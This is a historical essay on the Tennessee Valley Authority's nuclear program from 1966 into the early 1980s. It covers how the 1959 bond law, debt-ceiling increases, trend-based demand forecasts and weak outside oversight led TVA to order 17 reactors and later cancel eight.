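# The Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear program and the weakness of outside checks on it

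## What the TVA is and who can overrule it

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a corporation wholly owned by the United States government. Its main business is generating electricity for Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. It sets its own prices and has no shareholders. It ordered its first nuclear reactors in 1966 and eventually planned 17. By early 1995 it had cancelled eight of them and had three running, and it owed about $26 billion. These figures come from *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1995), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress.

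Many private utilities also ordered more reactors than they turned out to need. But a private utility had to submit its rates and plants to a state commission for approval, and its shareholders could lose money if the commission refused. TVA had no state commission or shareholders to answer to. It was overseen by the President and Congress, and it also dealt with auditors, lenders and a nuclear regulator. Their power over TVA's decisions depended mostly on two laws, passed in 1933 and 1959.

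### From dams to coal plants

Congress set up TVA in the *Tennessee Valley Authority Act* (1933) to improve navigation on the Tennessee River, control its floods and help farming and industry, starting from the federal works at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. According to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*, President Franklin Roosevelt saw it more broadly, as an experiment in regional planning that other parts of the country might copy. Selling electricity was at first secondary. The Act's clause on sales, reproduced in Milestone Documents' *Tennessee Valley Authority Act*, covers "the surplus power not used in its operations."

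It soon outgrew that description. The Second World War raised demand, and TVA began to build coal plants alongside its dams. In June 1966 its chairman, Aubrey Wagner, told a Senate hearing that the system drew on 47 hydroelectric projects and ten steam plants and supplied an area of 5.7 million people (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Revenue Bond Financing by the TVA*, 1966). TVA sold some power directly to federal installations and large factories. Most of the rest went to 158 distributors, the local utilities that resold it to households and firms. Nearly all of the distributors were city systems or cooperatives.

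Three full-time directors, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, ran all this and held every power the corporation had. Congress had never told them what to charge. Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, who helped write the 1933 Act, said at the same hearing, "We left that decision to the management of TVA." The directors were also free to choose what kinds of plant to build. They even approved the distributors' retail rates, so TVA regulated its own customers.

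### The bargain of 1959

For its first quarter century, TVA usually needed money from Congress to build a power plant, which was the one large limit on its freedom. In 1948 Congress withheld money for a plant TVA wanted, and Truman, in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Government Corporation Appropriation Act*, could only promise to ask again. By 1954, as Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky later recalled, it was apparent that Congress would not keep paying for power plants. He proposed that TVA sell bonds instead. Four years of argument followed, and TVA's *The Great Compromise* describes the outcome as a deal between "free-enterprise Republicans and public-power Democrats."

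The deal became law on August 6, 1959, as U.S. Congress' *Public Law 86-137* (1959). Its first part required TVA's power business to finance itself from electricity revenue and its own bonds. The board had to set rates high enough to cover running costs, payments to states and counties in place of taxes, interest and repayments on the bonds, and yearly payments to the Treasury for the money taxpayers had put in earlier. It could add whatever margin it thought desirable, with due regard to the aim of selling power at rates "as low as are feasible." Over each five-year period, it also had to put a sum at least equal to depreciation, the yearly wearing-out of its plants, into either reducing its capital obligations or buying new power assets, so it could meet this requirement entirely by building.

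Congress set the first debt ceiling by capping the bonds at $750 million outstanding at any one time. The United States would not guarantee them, and holders could be paid only from TVA's net power proceeds, roughly its revenue after running costs and payments in place of taxes. Previously, under *16 USC 831n*, which goes back to the 1933 Act, TVA could issue up to $50 million of bonds "on the credit of the United States," at prices the Treasury approved.

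Congress also limited where TVA could sell power, a restriction known as "the fence." Neighboring private companies feared that TVA, a cheap federal supplier, would take their customers once it had its own source of capital. Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia said in 1959 that two things had held TVA's expansion in check, the need for appropriations and a gentlemen's agreement with the private companies, and that the first was about to disappear. Congress therefore confined TVA and its distributors to the area they were serving on July 1, 1957, plus a margin of up to five miles. The margin could add no more than 2.5 percent or 2,000 square miles in all, whichever was less, and no more than 500 square miles in any one state. Congress exempted a few border towns by name, including Paducah, Kentucky.

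The fence protected neighboring utilities from TVA, but it also kept TVA from seeking new customers outside its territory. That restriction mattered more once demand fell short of forecasts, because a utility with too many plants needs more customers. TVA could still exchange power with certain other utilities or sell them a surplus.

As first enacted, the law required the President to send Congress TVA's construction program with any recommendation he had. It also barred TVA from starting most new plants until the program had been before Congress for 90 days, during which the two houses could modify it. Eight days later, on August 14, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 86-157* (1959) struck out both requirements, so neither the President nor Congress had a set opportunity to review a TVA plant before work began. Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 54* records that House Republicans had wanted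 to amend the original bill to give the President more control over TVA's budget, but lost a procedural vote, 244 to 166. Eisenhower signed the bill anyway, and TIME's *Precision Veto* likened the way he then got rid of a provision he disliked to an "item veto," the power to strike out part of a bill, which presidents did not have.

### How a reactor gets its license and its money

The owner of a nuclear plant needs a construction permit before building it and an operating license before running it. In 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for issuing both, and TVA's engineers expected to get the construction permit six to twelve months after applying. TVA placed its first reactor order in June 1966, for two units at Browns Ferry in northern Alabama, and the first was scheduled to start in the fall of 1970.

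In the study it gave the Senate committee that month, TVA estimated that the two units and their power lines would cost about $250 million. The first load of fuel would cost another $66 million, which TVA would pay in installments before delivery. None of this spending could earn anything until the reactors ran. Building the plant and running it for 25 years would cost about $263 per kilowatt of capacity, with later spending discounted to its value at the start. Construction and first fuel come to roughly $148 of that, so on TVA's early, optimistic estimate, somewhat more than half the cost fell before the first sale. Any construction overrun raises that share, because all of it falls before the plant has income, while interest on the loans keeps accumulating.

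A half-built reactor has very little other use, so canceling one three years in saves only the money the owner has yet to spend on it. An outside check on spending is therefore worth most before the owner orders the reactor. A later review may still prevent further losses, but much of what it decides is who pays for the earlier ones. A commission can make a private utility's shareholders pay, whereas TVA's losses could fall only on its customers or, if the corporation failed, on its lenders or the taxpayer.

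### Who could stop a plant in 1966

A body with great power over the economics of a nuclear plant may have none over its safety, or the reverse. The economic question is whether the region needs the plant and whether it is worth its price. The safety question is whether the builders and operators have done their work well enough that the reactor will not hurt anyone.

| Outside body | Concern | Could do | Could not do |
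|---|---|---|---|
| President | Both, at a distance | Choose directors as terms ended; propose laws | Approve TVA's rates or plants |
| Congress | Both, through legislation; money, through the debt ceiling | Change the law; refuse more borrowing; hold hearings | Count on a review of each new plant |
| Treasury | Money | Delay a bond sale; limit its interest rate | Reject the plant behind the bonds |
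| GAO | Money | Audit the books and report to Congress | Order TVA to change anything |
| State commissions and the Federal Power Commission | Money | Regulate the private utilities nearby | Review a TVA rate or plant |
| Bond buyers | Money | Ask for higher interest or stricter terms; refuse to lend | Veto a plant |
| Distributors | Money | Complain; leave when their contracts allowed | Vote on rates or plants |
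| Courts | Mostly money | Enforce the fence and other legal limits | Set TVA's rates or choose its plants |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Safety | Withhold a permit or license | Set TVA's rates or its budget |

The President's power over TVA lay in appointing and removing its directors, and it worked slowly. In 1933, U.S. Congress had staggered the directors' nine-year terms so that one ended every three years, which gave a President one regular appointment in a four-year term and sometimes two. Two appointees made a majority on the three-member board, so a patient President could change TVA's course. But he could not easily appoint a skeptic, because directors had to "profess a belief in the feasibility and wisdom" of the TVA Act, a requirement still in force in U.S. Congress' *2003 US Code* (2003). A President could dismiss a director in an extreme case, as Roosevelt did with the chairman,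 Arthur Morgan, in 1938, but dismissal was hardly a practical way to settle a disagreement about a power plant.

Congress had more power over TVA. It could rewrite the Act, and it controlled TVA's debt ceiling. When President Lyndon Johnson asked for the first increase in May 1966, he praised the ceiling for letting Congress "periodically review the TVA power operations." The review did little to constrain TVA that summer. TVA announced the Browns Ferry contract on June 17. Eleven days later, Wagner told the Senate hearing that $250 million of the original $750 million remained uncommitted, and that the two units just ordered would take all of it. Because the order fitted under the old ceiling, TVA had not needed anyone's permission to place it. Randolph, who chaired the hearing, asked for TVA's comparison of nuclear and coal costs, which TVA supplied for the record afterwards. The House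 had already passed the increase without opposition, and Johnson gave his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Increasing the Limitation on TVA Revenue Bonds* (1966) on August 12.

Congress could have stopped new borrowing outright by refusing to raise the ceiling, which no other body could do. But the ceiling applied only to total borrowing, so members who doubted one particular plant had no narrower way to block it. Because a plant took four or five years to build, a refusal also risked a power shortage in the valley some years later. Congress raised the ceiling three more times by 1979.

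Senator Ross Bass of Tennessee wanted to abolish it. He told the committee that lenders would do the job, because nobody would buy TVA's bonds if it were not financially sound. This is a reasonable argument for an ordinary company, and TVA's bonds did have to compete for buyers. The 1959 law also let the board promise bondholders that it would keep rates adequate and limit further issues. But lenders and customers have different interests. Lenders want repayment, and the law obliged the board to charge rates that would provide it. If a reactor proved unnecessary, the board could still repay bondholders in full by raising rates on customers who had few alternatives.

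Lenders had a second reason to doubt that TVA would default, which was that Washington seemed unlikely to let its own corporation fail, even though the bonds carried no federal guarantee. In a later bond offering, TVA described itself as a "wholly owned corporate agency and instrumentality of the United States of America" and immediately afterwards told buyers that the United States did not stand behind the bonds. GAO reported in 1995 that the financial community still saw an implicit guarantee, believing that the government would rescue TVA whatever the law provided. It is difficult to tell how much this belief helped TVA in 1966. Its long-term bonds then had the highest ratings from Moody's and Standard and Poor's and paid between 4.44 and 4.69 percent, in line with the best corporate bonds. But TVA was in good financial health and might have earned those terms anyway. The belief matters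 more for explaining how TVA could still borrow in later years, when its debt had grown enormously.

The Treasury had limited power over TVA's bond sales. TVA had to give it 15 days' notice of a sale, and the Secretary could object to the timing or the maximum interest rate. If he had not approved within seven working days, TVA could issue short-term notes to the Treasury for the same amount, and the law required him to buy them, up to $150 million outstanding. If they still had not agreed after eight months, TVA could, without his approval, sell enough bonds to pay off the notes.

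State commissions were the main check on private utilities' spending. A commission gave a utility an exclusive territory and let it recover its costs plus a regulated profit. In exchange, the commission ruled on its retail rates and new plants. In the 1980s many commissions used this authority to examine whether utilities had spent sensibly on reactors. Neither the state commissions nor the Federal Power Commission, which supervised private companies' wholesale sales, had authority over TVA's rates and plants. The GAO could examine TVA's accounts, but it could only report its findings to Congress. TVA had no Inspector General until the 1980s.

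The distributors had perhaps the best reason to care what TVA did, since their customers paid for everything. But they had no seats on the board, and by 1995 nearly all their contracts required ten years' notice to leave. Courts could hold TVA to the limits in its Act, and Randolph had expected much litigation over the boundaries of the fence. Courts had little basis for overruling TVA on rates and construction, however, because Congress had left so much to the board's judgment. Congress protected the bonds even further by making a statement printed on each one conclusive evidence that it was valid.

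TVA's financial independence did not exempt it from safety review. It needed a permit from the AEC before it could start building a reactor, and the AEC had a separate Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to examine designs. TVA conceded in its own study that the proposed reactors went beyond anything the AEC had licensed, yet it signed the contract before applying for the permit, relying on its engineers' and consultants' opinion that the plant could pass.

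The AEC was also one of TVA's largest customers. Two of its plants bought power directly from TVA in 1966, and Bass told the committee that the AEC's works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had at one time used 55 percent of all the power TVA produced. This was an odd position for a safety regulator, though nothing in the hearing suggests that it softened the AEC's judgment of Browns Ferry. The arrangement ended in 1975, when a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which did not build bombs or buy power for plants of its own, took over the licensing and inspection of reactors.

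## 1966–1975: Seventeen reactors planned on a forecast of doubling demand

TVA picked its first reactors by competitive bidding. Its chairman, Wagner, told a Senate hearing in 1970 that TVA had taken bids in 1966 on a coal plant and a nuclear plant, each with its fuel supply, and that the nuclear plant was cheaper (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Increase in Statutory Limitation*, 1970). In June 1966 he had told a local newspaper that TVA could clearly best assure the region of cheap power "by building a nuclear plant" (reprinted in TVA 2012).

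TVA knew far more about coal power than nuclear power. It was already burning 27 million tons of coal a year, whereas nobody had yet run a reactor like the two it ordered for Browns Ferry. According to the American Nuclear Society's *TVA Prepares to Write Final Nuclear Chapters*, they were the first of General Electric's BWR/4 model. At 1,065 megawatts each, they were also the most powerful boiling-water reactors on order. Bradford (2016), a former nuclear regulator, writes that every reactor in TVA's program was at least four times as large as any American plant that had run for a significant time. This describes 1966 better than 1974, since several larger plants had started up elsewhere by then.

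When TVA next compared coal and nuclear power, while planning its second nuclear plant, the two cost about the same, and it started one of each: Sequoyah, a nuclear plant near Chattanooga, and Cumberland, a coal plant west of Nashville. In 1970 it invited coal companies to bid again so that it could compare the price of coal power with that of two more reactors, but none of them bid.

By then TVA had good reasons to want a fuel other than coal, which it was having serious trouble buying. It liked to keep a 60-day supply, but on the morning of the 1970 hearing it had about ten days' worth, and one plant had only 3.1 days' worth. It was receiving roughly 70 percent of the coal it had under contract. For years it had paid 18 or 19 cents per million British thermal units of coal; the day before the hearing it paid 40 cents. Wagner blamed a shortage of rail cars, exports, a new mine safety law,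 and the oil and metal companies that had bought eight of the ten largest coal producers. Coal also polluted the air. TVA was spending about $100 million on equipment to catch fly ash and did not yet have a way to control sulfur dioxide.

James Cross, TVA's assistant power manager, later said in The Christian Science Monitor's *TVA pushes ahead with giant nuclear power complex* that TVA had compared nuclear costs with those of large coal plants before each nuclear decision. In at least one year, 1970, TVA had to make that comparison without a price from any coal supplier.

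That summer TVA announced a rate increase averaging 23 percent. Wagner attributed about 60 percent of it to coal and 15 percent to the late delivery of equipment for a large nuclear plant, which forced TVA to buy the power the plant should have been producing.

### Seven plants in eight years

TVA ordered the 17 reactors between June 1966 and August 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society, whose history draws on TVA's brochures and an AEC yearbook for 1971. Cross gave the same span of years. GAO wrote in 1995 that TVA announced all 17 in 1966, but testimony from the period contradicts this. In August 1970 Wagner told the Senate committee that TVA had five reactors under construction and had just opened bids on two more. When Senator Cooper asked whether TVA would build only nuclear plants from then on, Wagner said it depended on the relative costs. In the table below, the order dates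 and sizes come from the American Nuclear Society's history, and the years when work began come from GAO.

| Plant | Ordered | Reactors | Net size of each | Work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, Alabama | June 1966; third unit June 1967 | Three General Electric boiling-water (BWR/4) | 1,065 MW | 1967–1968 |
| Sequoyah, Tennessee | April 1968 | Two Westinghouse pressurized-water | 1,124 MW | 1970 |
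| Watts Bar, Tennessee | August 1970 | Two Westinghouse pressurized-water | 1,169 MW | 1973 |
| Bellefonte, Alabama | August 1970 | Two Babcock & Wilcox pressurized-water | 1,175 MW | 1974 |
| Hartsville, Tennessee | December 1972 | Four General Electric boiling-water (BWR/6) | 1,285 MW | 1976–1977 |
| Phipps Bend, Tennessee | August 1974 | Two General Electric boiling-water (BWR/6) | About 1,300 MW | 1977 |
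| Yellow Creek, Mississippi | August 1974 | Two Combustion Engineering pressurized-water | About 1,300 MW | 1978 |

From 1966, TVA ordered reactors in stages, every two years or so, which gave others several chances to object and to ask whether the earlier plants were going well. Progress was slow, and the first Browns Ferry unit, promised for 1970, did not enter commercial service until August 1, 1974. By then TVA had ordered 13 reactors without having run one commercially, and it ordered the last four that same month.

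TVA later said it had tried to build 17 reactors simultaneously, and Bradford counts 16 under construction in 1974. But by GAO's dates, TVA had eight reactors under construction that year and another eight on order. The number under construction peaked at 14 in 1978, when the other three, at Browns Ferry, were running.

TVA's expected costs climbed quickly. In 1966 it estimated that the first two Browns Ferry units would cost $250 million, or about $117 per kilowatt. In 1970 Wagner told senators that TVA's completed coal plants had cost an average of $125 per kilowatt, and that future plants might cost twice as much. TVA's first estimate for Bellefonte was $650 million, or about $277 per kilowatt. By 1976, within about two years of the start of work, the estimate had risen to $1.2 billion, or about $511 per kilowatt, and TVA had postponed the opening by nearly three years, according to GAO's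 *Bellefonte Nuclear Plant*. GAO attributed the increase to inflation, delays, interest and extra hours of construction labor. General inflation accounts for part of the rise since 1966, so these figures overstate how much harder the plants had become to build.

### Forecasting by extending a trend

TVA needed this many reactors only if demand kept growing at its past rate. Its forecasters used trend analysis, which extends past growth into the future. Demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year nationally, enough to double in roughly ten years, and by about 8 percent in TVA's area, enough to double in nine. In 1970 TVA had 19,400 megawatts of capacity and was building another 10,300. Wagner expected TVA to need all of it by the end of 1975, and he told the Senate Committee on Public Works that TVA would have to begin building another 30,000 megawatts during the decade.

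Small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in demand over the time it takes to build a reactor. If demand starts at 100 units, after ten years it reaches 216 with annual growth of 8 percent, but only 122 with growth of 2 percent. A utility that builds for 216 units when demand reaches only 122 has 94 units of excess capacity, almost as much as the original demand.

The next table applies this arithmetic to TVA's 19,400 megawatts of capacity, for three construction times. In 1966 TVA expected to finish its first reactor in about four years. By 1970 Wagner allowed six, and by 1976 TVA told the public to expect eight to ten. The table uses capacity in place of peak load, the highest demand at any one time. TVA's peak load was somewhat lower, because a utility keeps spare plants for breakdowns, but the result is the same if that reserve grows in proportion to demand.

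| Years from decision to first power | 100 units at 8 percent | 100 units at 2 percent | Excess capacity | Equivalent in 1,200-megawatt reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 136 | 108 | 5,400 MW | 4 or 5 |
| 6 | 159 | 113 | 8,900 MW | 7 or 8 |
| 10 | 216 | 122 | 18,200 MW | 15 |

At ten years the excess is 15 reactors, close to TVA's whole program. The table also shows the danger of construction delays. They forced TVA to forecast further ahead, so the same mistake about growth would leave it with more than three times as many surplus reactors.

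GAO later compared TVA's forecasts from the 1970s with actual demand. Forecasts made four and five years ahead missed by an average of 17.7 percent, while some utility forecasters told GAO that 5 percent was reasonable. An error of 17.7 percent on the 30,000 megawatts TVA planned for 1975 would equal the capacity of more than four reactors. A plant took eight years to complete, so planning one required forecasts that looked even further ahead.

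Forecasters could have noticed at the time that growth was slowing, at least among households. A 1967 TVA brochure, which the American Nuclear Society quotes, showed residential use doubling between 1950 and 1954 and again between 1954 and 1960, with the next doubling due in 1968. Those periods of four, six and eight years imply annual growth of about 19, 12 and 9 percent. If the pattern continued, the next doubling would take longer still. This was plausible because about 30 percent of homes in the region already had electric heating and so could not add to demand by switching to it. Customers also used nearly twice as much electricity as the national average by 1970. However, household use was only part of TVA's load, and total demand was still growing by 8 percent.

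Trend analysis also ignored prices. The average household in the Tennessee Valley had paid about one cent per kilowatt-hour, compared with two cents nationally. The method could not account for how customers might respond to a 23 percent increase, or to the further increases needed to pay for plants that cost twice as much as before. TVA only later adopted models that included prices and economic growth.

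Selling power to the AEC carried a separate risk. The AEC's uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge and Paducah were drawing 1,340 megawatts in 1970 and expected to draw 3,165 by the spring of 1976, an increase equal to the output of about one and a half reactors. Wagner said that TVA started new capacity for the AEC only when it had a firm contract, which was sensible. But demand for enriched uranium depended partly on how many reactors other utilities built, so a national slowdown in nuclear power could reduce TVA's sales to these plants, in addition to any harm to its own nuclear program.

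### How far the forecast was defensible

Many other utilities used the same forecasting method as TVA and reached similar conclusions. The AEC forecast in 1972 that the country would need 1,000 reactors by 2000, as Bradford recalls. In the summer of 1970, the evidence of error mostly suggested that utilities were building too little. Wagner told the 1970 hearing that TVA had underestimated demand more often than it had overestimated it, and that critics were accusing the industry of planning too little. A couple of weeks earlier, New York had run so short of power that the White House asked the AEC to cut its own use, which freed TVA electricity to help relieve the city through a chain of neighboring systems.

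When forecasters all extend the same kind of trend, their agreement is weaker evidence, because one break in the trend makes them all wrong. Still, it would be unfair to blame TVA for missing in 1966 or 1970 what almost everyone else in its industry missed.

TVA also argued, in a 1976 brochure, that too little capacity would do much more serious social and economic harm than building too soon. This argument is persuasive if demand grows quickly, but it was uncertain whether fast growth would continue. At 8 percent growth, a system of TVA's size in 1970 would absorb a surplus reactor in about nine months, so a utility that built early would pay only a little extra interest before it needed the plant. At 2 percent, the same reactor would take three years to absorb, and the 15 surplus reactors in the example would take almost 30 years.

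The defense also weakens with each order. TVA ordered Phipps Bend and Yellow Creek about ten months after the oil embargo of October 1973, which pushed up energy prices and interrupted growth in electricity use. In 1976 TVA still expected nuclear plants to make up 45 percent of its capacity by 1985.

### TVA as its own builder

Private utilities commonly hired an engineering firm to design a nuclear plant around the reactor, and often a contractor to build it. TVA bought the reactors and turbines from manufacturers and did most of the rest with its own engineers and construction workers, as it had with its dams and coal plants. This saved TVA from paying a contractor's profit, let it move experienced people from one project to the next, and spared it from negotiating with another company whenever a design changed.

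But hiring a contractor can give an owner a useful check on the work. The owner can hold the contractor to a price and has a reason to inspect its work suspiciously. When the work goes wrong, the two sides argue over who should pay, which exposes the problem. TVA had much less of this check because it estimated the plant's cost, designed it, supplied the labor and decided whether to continue. When Bellefonte needed more hours of labor than TVA had planned, TVA's customers paid for them, with no outside builder to share the loss.

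Self-building had similar consequences for quality assurance, the inspections and records that prove a nuclear plant was built as designed. TVA employed both the inspectors and the people whose work they inspected, and it paid for any delay an inspector caused. When Cooper asked in 1970 how TVA knew that its coal suppliers were restoring strip-mined land, Wagner answered that the inspector came from TVA's forestry staff, not the power office, which gave TVA "a sort of an independent check." That arrangement may have been enough for land restoration, but at a nuclear plant, an inspector from another department would still answer to the same three directors, who had promised the region power by a certain date. Federal inspectors could also examine the work, but they relied heavily on the builder's own records.

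An organization that builds for itself gains most when it repeats a design, which TVA did only in part. By 1974 it had bought reactors from all four American manufacturers, including two generations of General Electric's boiling-water design. Its best chance to repeat a design came with the six reactors for Hartsville and Phipps Bend, which followed a standard General Electric plan, and TVA saved some money by ordering their equipment together. But those six were among its last orders, and they competed for engineers with plants already under construction. In its 2012 paper, TVA said that because of lessons from these years it would build only one nuclear project at a time.

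### Four increases of the debt ceiling

Wagner told the Senate committee in 1970 that TVA could not start a plant without authority to borrow enough to finish it. This gave Congress repeated chances to examine the program. The chance in 1966 came too late for Browns Ferry, and Congress raised TVA's borrowing limit to $1.75 billion.

TVA had committed all of that by 1970. Robert Jones of Alabama, chairman of the House Subcommittee on Flood Control, opened its June hearing by calling a new increase urgent. He had helped introduce the 1959 bond law, and he recalled that his committee had expected the ceiling to "require a review and increase" after five to seven years. He evidently assumed that a review would lead to an increase. All seven Senate sponsors of the bill came from states that TVA served. The Senate hearing lasted one day in August, and only Wagner and his colleagues testified. Senators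 spent most of it on coal, especially exports, rail cars and strip mining.

The only serious challenge to the forecast came from the President's administration. George Shultz, who ran the budget office, wrote of the "tenuous nature of projecting the growth of peak demand" and of uncertainty about how much power the AEC would need. The administration therefore wanted a ceiling of $3.5 billion instead of the $5 billion in the bill. Cooper read the passage aloud and asked Wagner whether his estimates were tenuous. "Any estimate is an estimate," Wagner replied, adding that TVA's had generally been good. Wagner officially supported the lower figure. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee urged the committee to approve the full $5 billion so that TVA could make commitments without "having to come back at an early date."

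Congress chose a ceiling of $5 billion, which delayed the next review. Wagner had estimated that $3.5 billion would last between two and four and a half years, which would have brought TVA back to Congress between late 1972 and early 1975. TVA ordered its last eight reactors during those years, and with the higher ceiling it did not return until after it had ordered them all.

Senator Everett Jordan of North Carolina came close to asking why TVA needed no other supervision. He said he believed his state's utilities commission had recently refused power companies a rate increase they had sought because of coal costs, and he asked who set TVA's rates. Wagner said that the board did, and that the real test of any system of regulation was what customers paid, which in TVA's case was half the national average. GAO found that in 1974 TVA's residential customers still paid between 27.8 and 47.7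 percent less than those of neighboring utilities. But low prices were a poor way to judge the reactors, because they reflected dams and coal plants that TVA had built cheaply years before, and most of the cost of the nuclear program was not yet included in customers' bills.

Lenders came closer than Congress to interrupting TVA's plans. TVA had promised bondholders that it would not add to its outstanding bonds unless its power business had earned a minimum amount over the previous five years. The minimum was $200 million, plus $15 million for roughly every quarter of a percentage point by which the Treasury's average interest cost exceeded 3.25 percent. That cost averaged 4.418 percent for the five years to mid-1970, which raised the minimum to $275 million. TVA had earned $273 million, so it could not sell additional bonds of the same rank the following year. Without higher electricity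 rates, it expected to fall short by $48.6 million the year after.

The test did force TVA to act, but it measured only income. TVA could therefore meet it by raising rates, without changing its construction program.

The 1975 increase gave Congress its best opportunity to intervene. TVA had ordered all 17 reactors but, by GAO's dates, had not begun building the last eight, which it later cancelled. Stopping them then would have cost far less than stopping them half-built. TVA also plainly needed the money. Even at Bellefonte's first estimate per kilowatt, the 12 reactors it had ordered since August 1970 would cost about $4.2 billion, on top of the $1.75 billion already committed to earlier plants. Some of this could come from revenue, but TVA had ordered reactors faster than the careful rule Wagner described in 1970 allowed.

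The House Committee on Public Works and Transportation's *TVA bonding authority* (1975) records a hearing in September. On November 26, the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 9472* (1975) recommended that President Gerald Ford sign the bill, which set a $15 billion ceiling on TVA's bonds. The Treasury had no objection. Five years earlier, the budget office had resisted a $5 billion ceiling because demand was hard to predict, and the energy crisis had since made it even harder to predict. The bill became law on November 28 as Congress' *Public Law 94-139* (1975).

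In February 1979 two Senate committees considered TVA's borrowing limit. One held a hearing in Knoxville, where TVA had its headquarters (Senate Committee on the Budget's *TVA bonded indebtedness ceiling* (1979)), and eight days later the other took up the bill to raise the limit (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Increasing the Tennessee Valley Authority bond ceiling* (1979)). Congress still doubled the limit to $30 billion that October, after the March accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Congress' *Public Law 96-97* (1979) changed only the dollar figure and set no condition on which reactors TVA could finish with the money.

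GAO counts these four increases to the ceiling. Some websites state that Congress raised it forty times, a mistake that may come from the fact that the increases brought it to $30 billion, forty times the original $750 million.

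## 1973–1984: Demand falls short and eight reactors are cancelled

When TVA ordered its last four reactors in August 1974, it expected demand to grow by 7 percent a year for the next decade. GAO's *TVA Is Justified In Deferring The Yellow Creek Unit 1 Nuclear Powerplant* (1982) found that demand had grown by only 0.9 percent a year between 1973 and 1981 and had been falling since 1977. At 7 percent a year, demand would have risen by 72 percent over those eight years instead of about 7 percent.

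The oil embargo of 1973 caused part of the shortfall by slowing the economy. The Tennessee Valley's output grew 7.1 percent a year from 1970 to 1973, compared with 4.7 percent nationally. From 1973 to 1979 it grew 2.0 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent nationally, according to figures that Peach (1980), director of GAO's energy division, gave a Senate committee.

Customers were also responding to TVA's rates, which rose by 19 percent a year from 1973 to 1979 and nearly tripled. The average household cut its use from 15,400 kilowatt-hours in 1973 to 14,097 in 1981. In 1981 the number of residential customers grew by about 2 percent, but their total electricity use fell by about 2 percent.

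Large factories faced even steeper increases. Groups representing TVA's industrial customers told GAO that their rates rose by 22 percent in 1971, 38 percent in 1975 and 46 percent in 1976, which together multiplied the price by about two and a half. By the groups' count, the average industrial rate went from 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1970 to more than 4 cents in 1983. They had an interest in making TVA look expensive, but GAO also found a steep rise, of 19 percent a year. Electricity can make up 30 to 40 percent of the cost of producing aluminum, glass or chemicals, so these companies had good reason to close or move plants. TVA's industrial sales fell from about 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to about 16 billion in 1993. TVA's rates account for only some of this loss, because foreign competition also hurt the aluminum makers.

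TVA was even losing business from the federal government. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the uranium enrichment plants, had contracted for more than 4,000 megawatts from 1985 but was taking only about 1,600 in 1981. It was also buying power for its plants in Kentucky and Ohio from two other suppliers, at prices 16 to 32 percent below TVA's. TVA's planners therefore expected the department to cut its purchases from TVA first if it needed less power. The department later cancelled its TVA contract.

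### How building could raise rates and cut sales

Most of the cost of a nuclear plant is fixed, so TVA owes the same interest on its bonds however much electricity it sells. If a new plant adds to these costs but demand does not grow, TVA has to charge more for each kilowatt-hour. Some customers then use less or leave, and TVA has to divide the same fixed costs among fewer kilowatt-hours, which raises the price again.

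Suppose a utility sells 100 units of electricity, has fixed costs of $100 and spends $1 on fuel for each unit. It must charge $2 a unit. It then builds a plant it does not need, which adds $40 to its fixed costs. If customers bought as much as before, the price would rise by 20 percent, to $2.40. But higher prices reduce sales, by an amount that depends on the price elasticity of demand. Peach used an elasticity of 0.5 as an illustration, meaning that a 1 percent increase in price cuts sales by half a percent. The table shows where price and sales would settle at different elasticities after adjusting to each other.

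| Price elasticity | Final price per unit | Increase in price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.40 | 20 percent | 100 |
| 0.5 | $2.59 | 30 percent | 88 |
| 1 | $3.33 | 67 percent | 60 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, lost sales turn a 20 percent rate increase into a 30 percent increase. At an elasticity of 1, the increase is more than three times what the utility would expect if it ignored its customers' response. TVA's forecasters told GAO in 1980 that their elasticity estimates might be too low, but that they needed another three or four years of data to find out.

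The loop does not explain most of the rate increases of the 1970s, which owed much to fuel costs and inflation. Peach reported that the last six reactors on TVA's schedule had required only about $216 million of revenue from 1974 to 1980. The largest yearly increase, in 1980, was half a mill (a twentieth of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, when TVA needed about 27 mills per kilowatt-hour in all. But the effect of construction was going to grow. TVA expected the revenue it needed per kilowatt-hour to rise by 24 percent in 1981 and 17 percent in 1982. If it kept to its construction schedule, its yearly interest bill would rise from $848 million in 1980 to about $6.6 billion in 2000, before adjusting for inflation. That bill included interest on borrowing to replace old coal plants as well as to finish the reactors.

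While it was building plants, TVA also lent customers money for heat pumps, insulation and solar water heaters to reduce demand. Such loans make sense if using less electricity lets a utility avoid building a plant, but when the utility has surplus capacity, they mostly reduce the sales over which it can spread its fixed costs. Under TVA's low forecast of 1980, these programs would have raised the average cost of power until about 2002, even if TVA had cancelled four reactors.

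### New directors and a new forecast

President Jimmy Carter began to change the TVA board in 1977. His most important appointment was S. David Freeman, who became its chairman and, according to Nashville's public radio station, WPLN, later oversaw the cancellation of the reactors. Before the cancellations, though, TVA began work at Yellow Creek in 1978 and went to Congress in February 1979 to support the bill that doubled its debt ceiling.

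The Tennessean reported that Freeman and another director, Richard Freeman, also argued publicly for continuing the program but did not release the new demand forecast on which they relied. The chairman expected demand to grow, partly because TVA would have plenty of power to attract new industries. This reverses the usual argument for a power plant, in which expected demand justifies the new capacity.

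TVA's forecasts gradually made this position harder to defend. In 1977 TVA still produced a single forecast, mostly by extending past trends. GAO criticized this in November 1978 and urged TVA to find out how customers actually used electricity and to prepare several forecasts. TVA then surveyed 9,400 households about their homes and appliances, and modeled how demand would respond to economic growth, the price of electricity, the price of substitutes such as gas, conservation, and the needs of the uranium plants. By varying its assumptions about these factors, TVA produced 162 possible forecasts, from which it drew a high, a medium and a low one.

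TVA's medium forecast of annual demand growth to 1990 fell from 3.3 percent in April 1980 to 2.5 percent that August and 1.3 percent in December 1981. Some of this decline came from better methods, but each new forecast also reflected more bad news about the economy.

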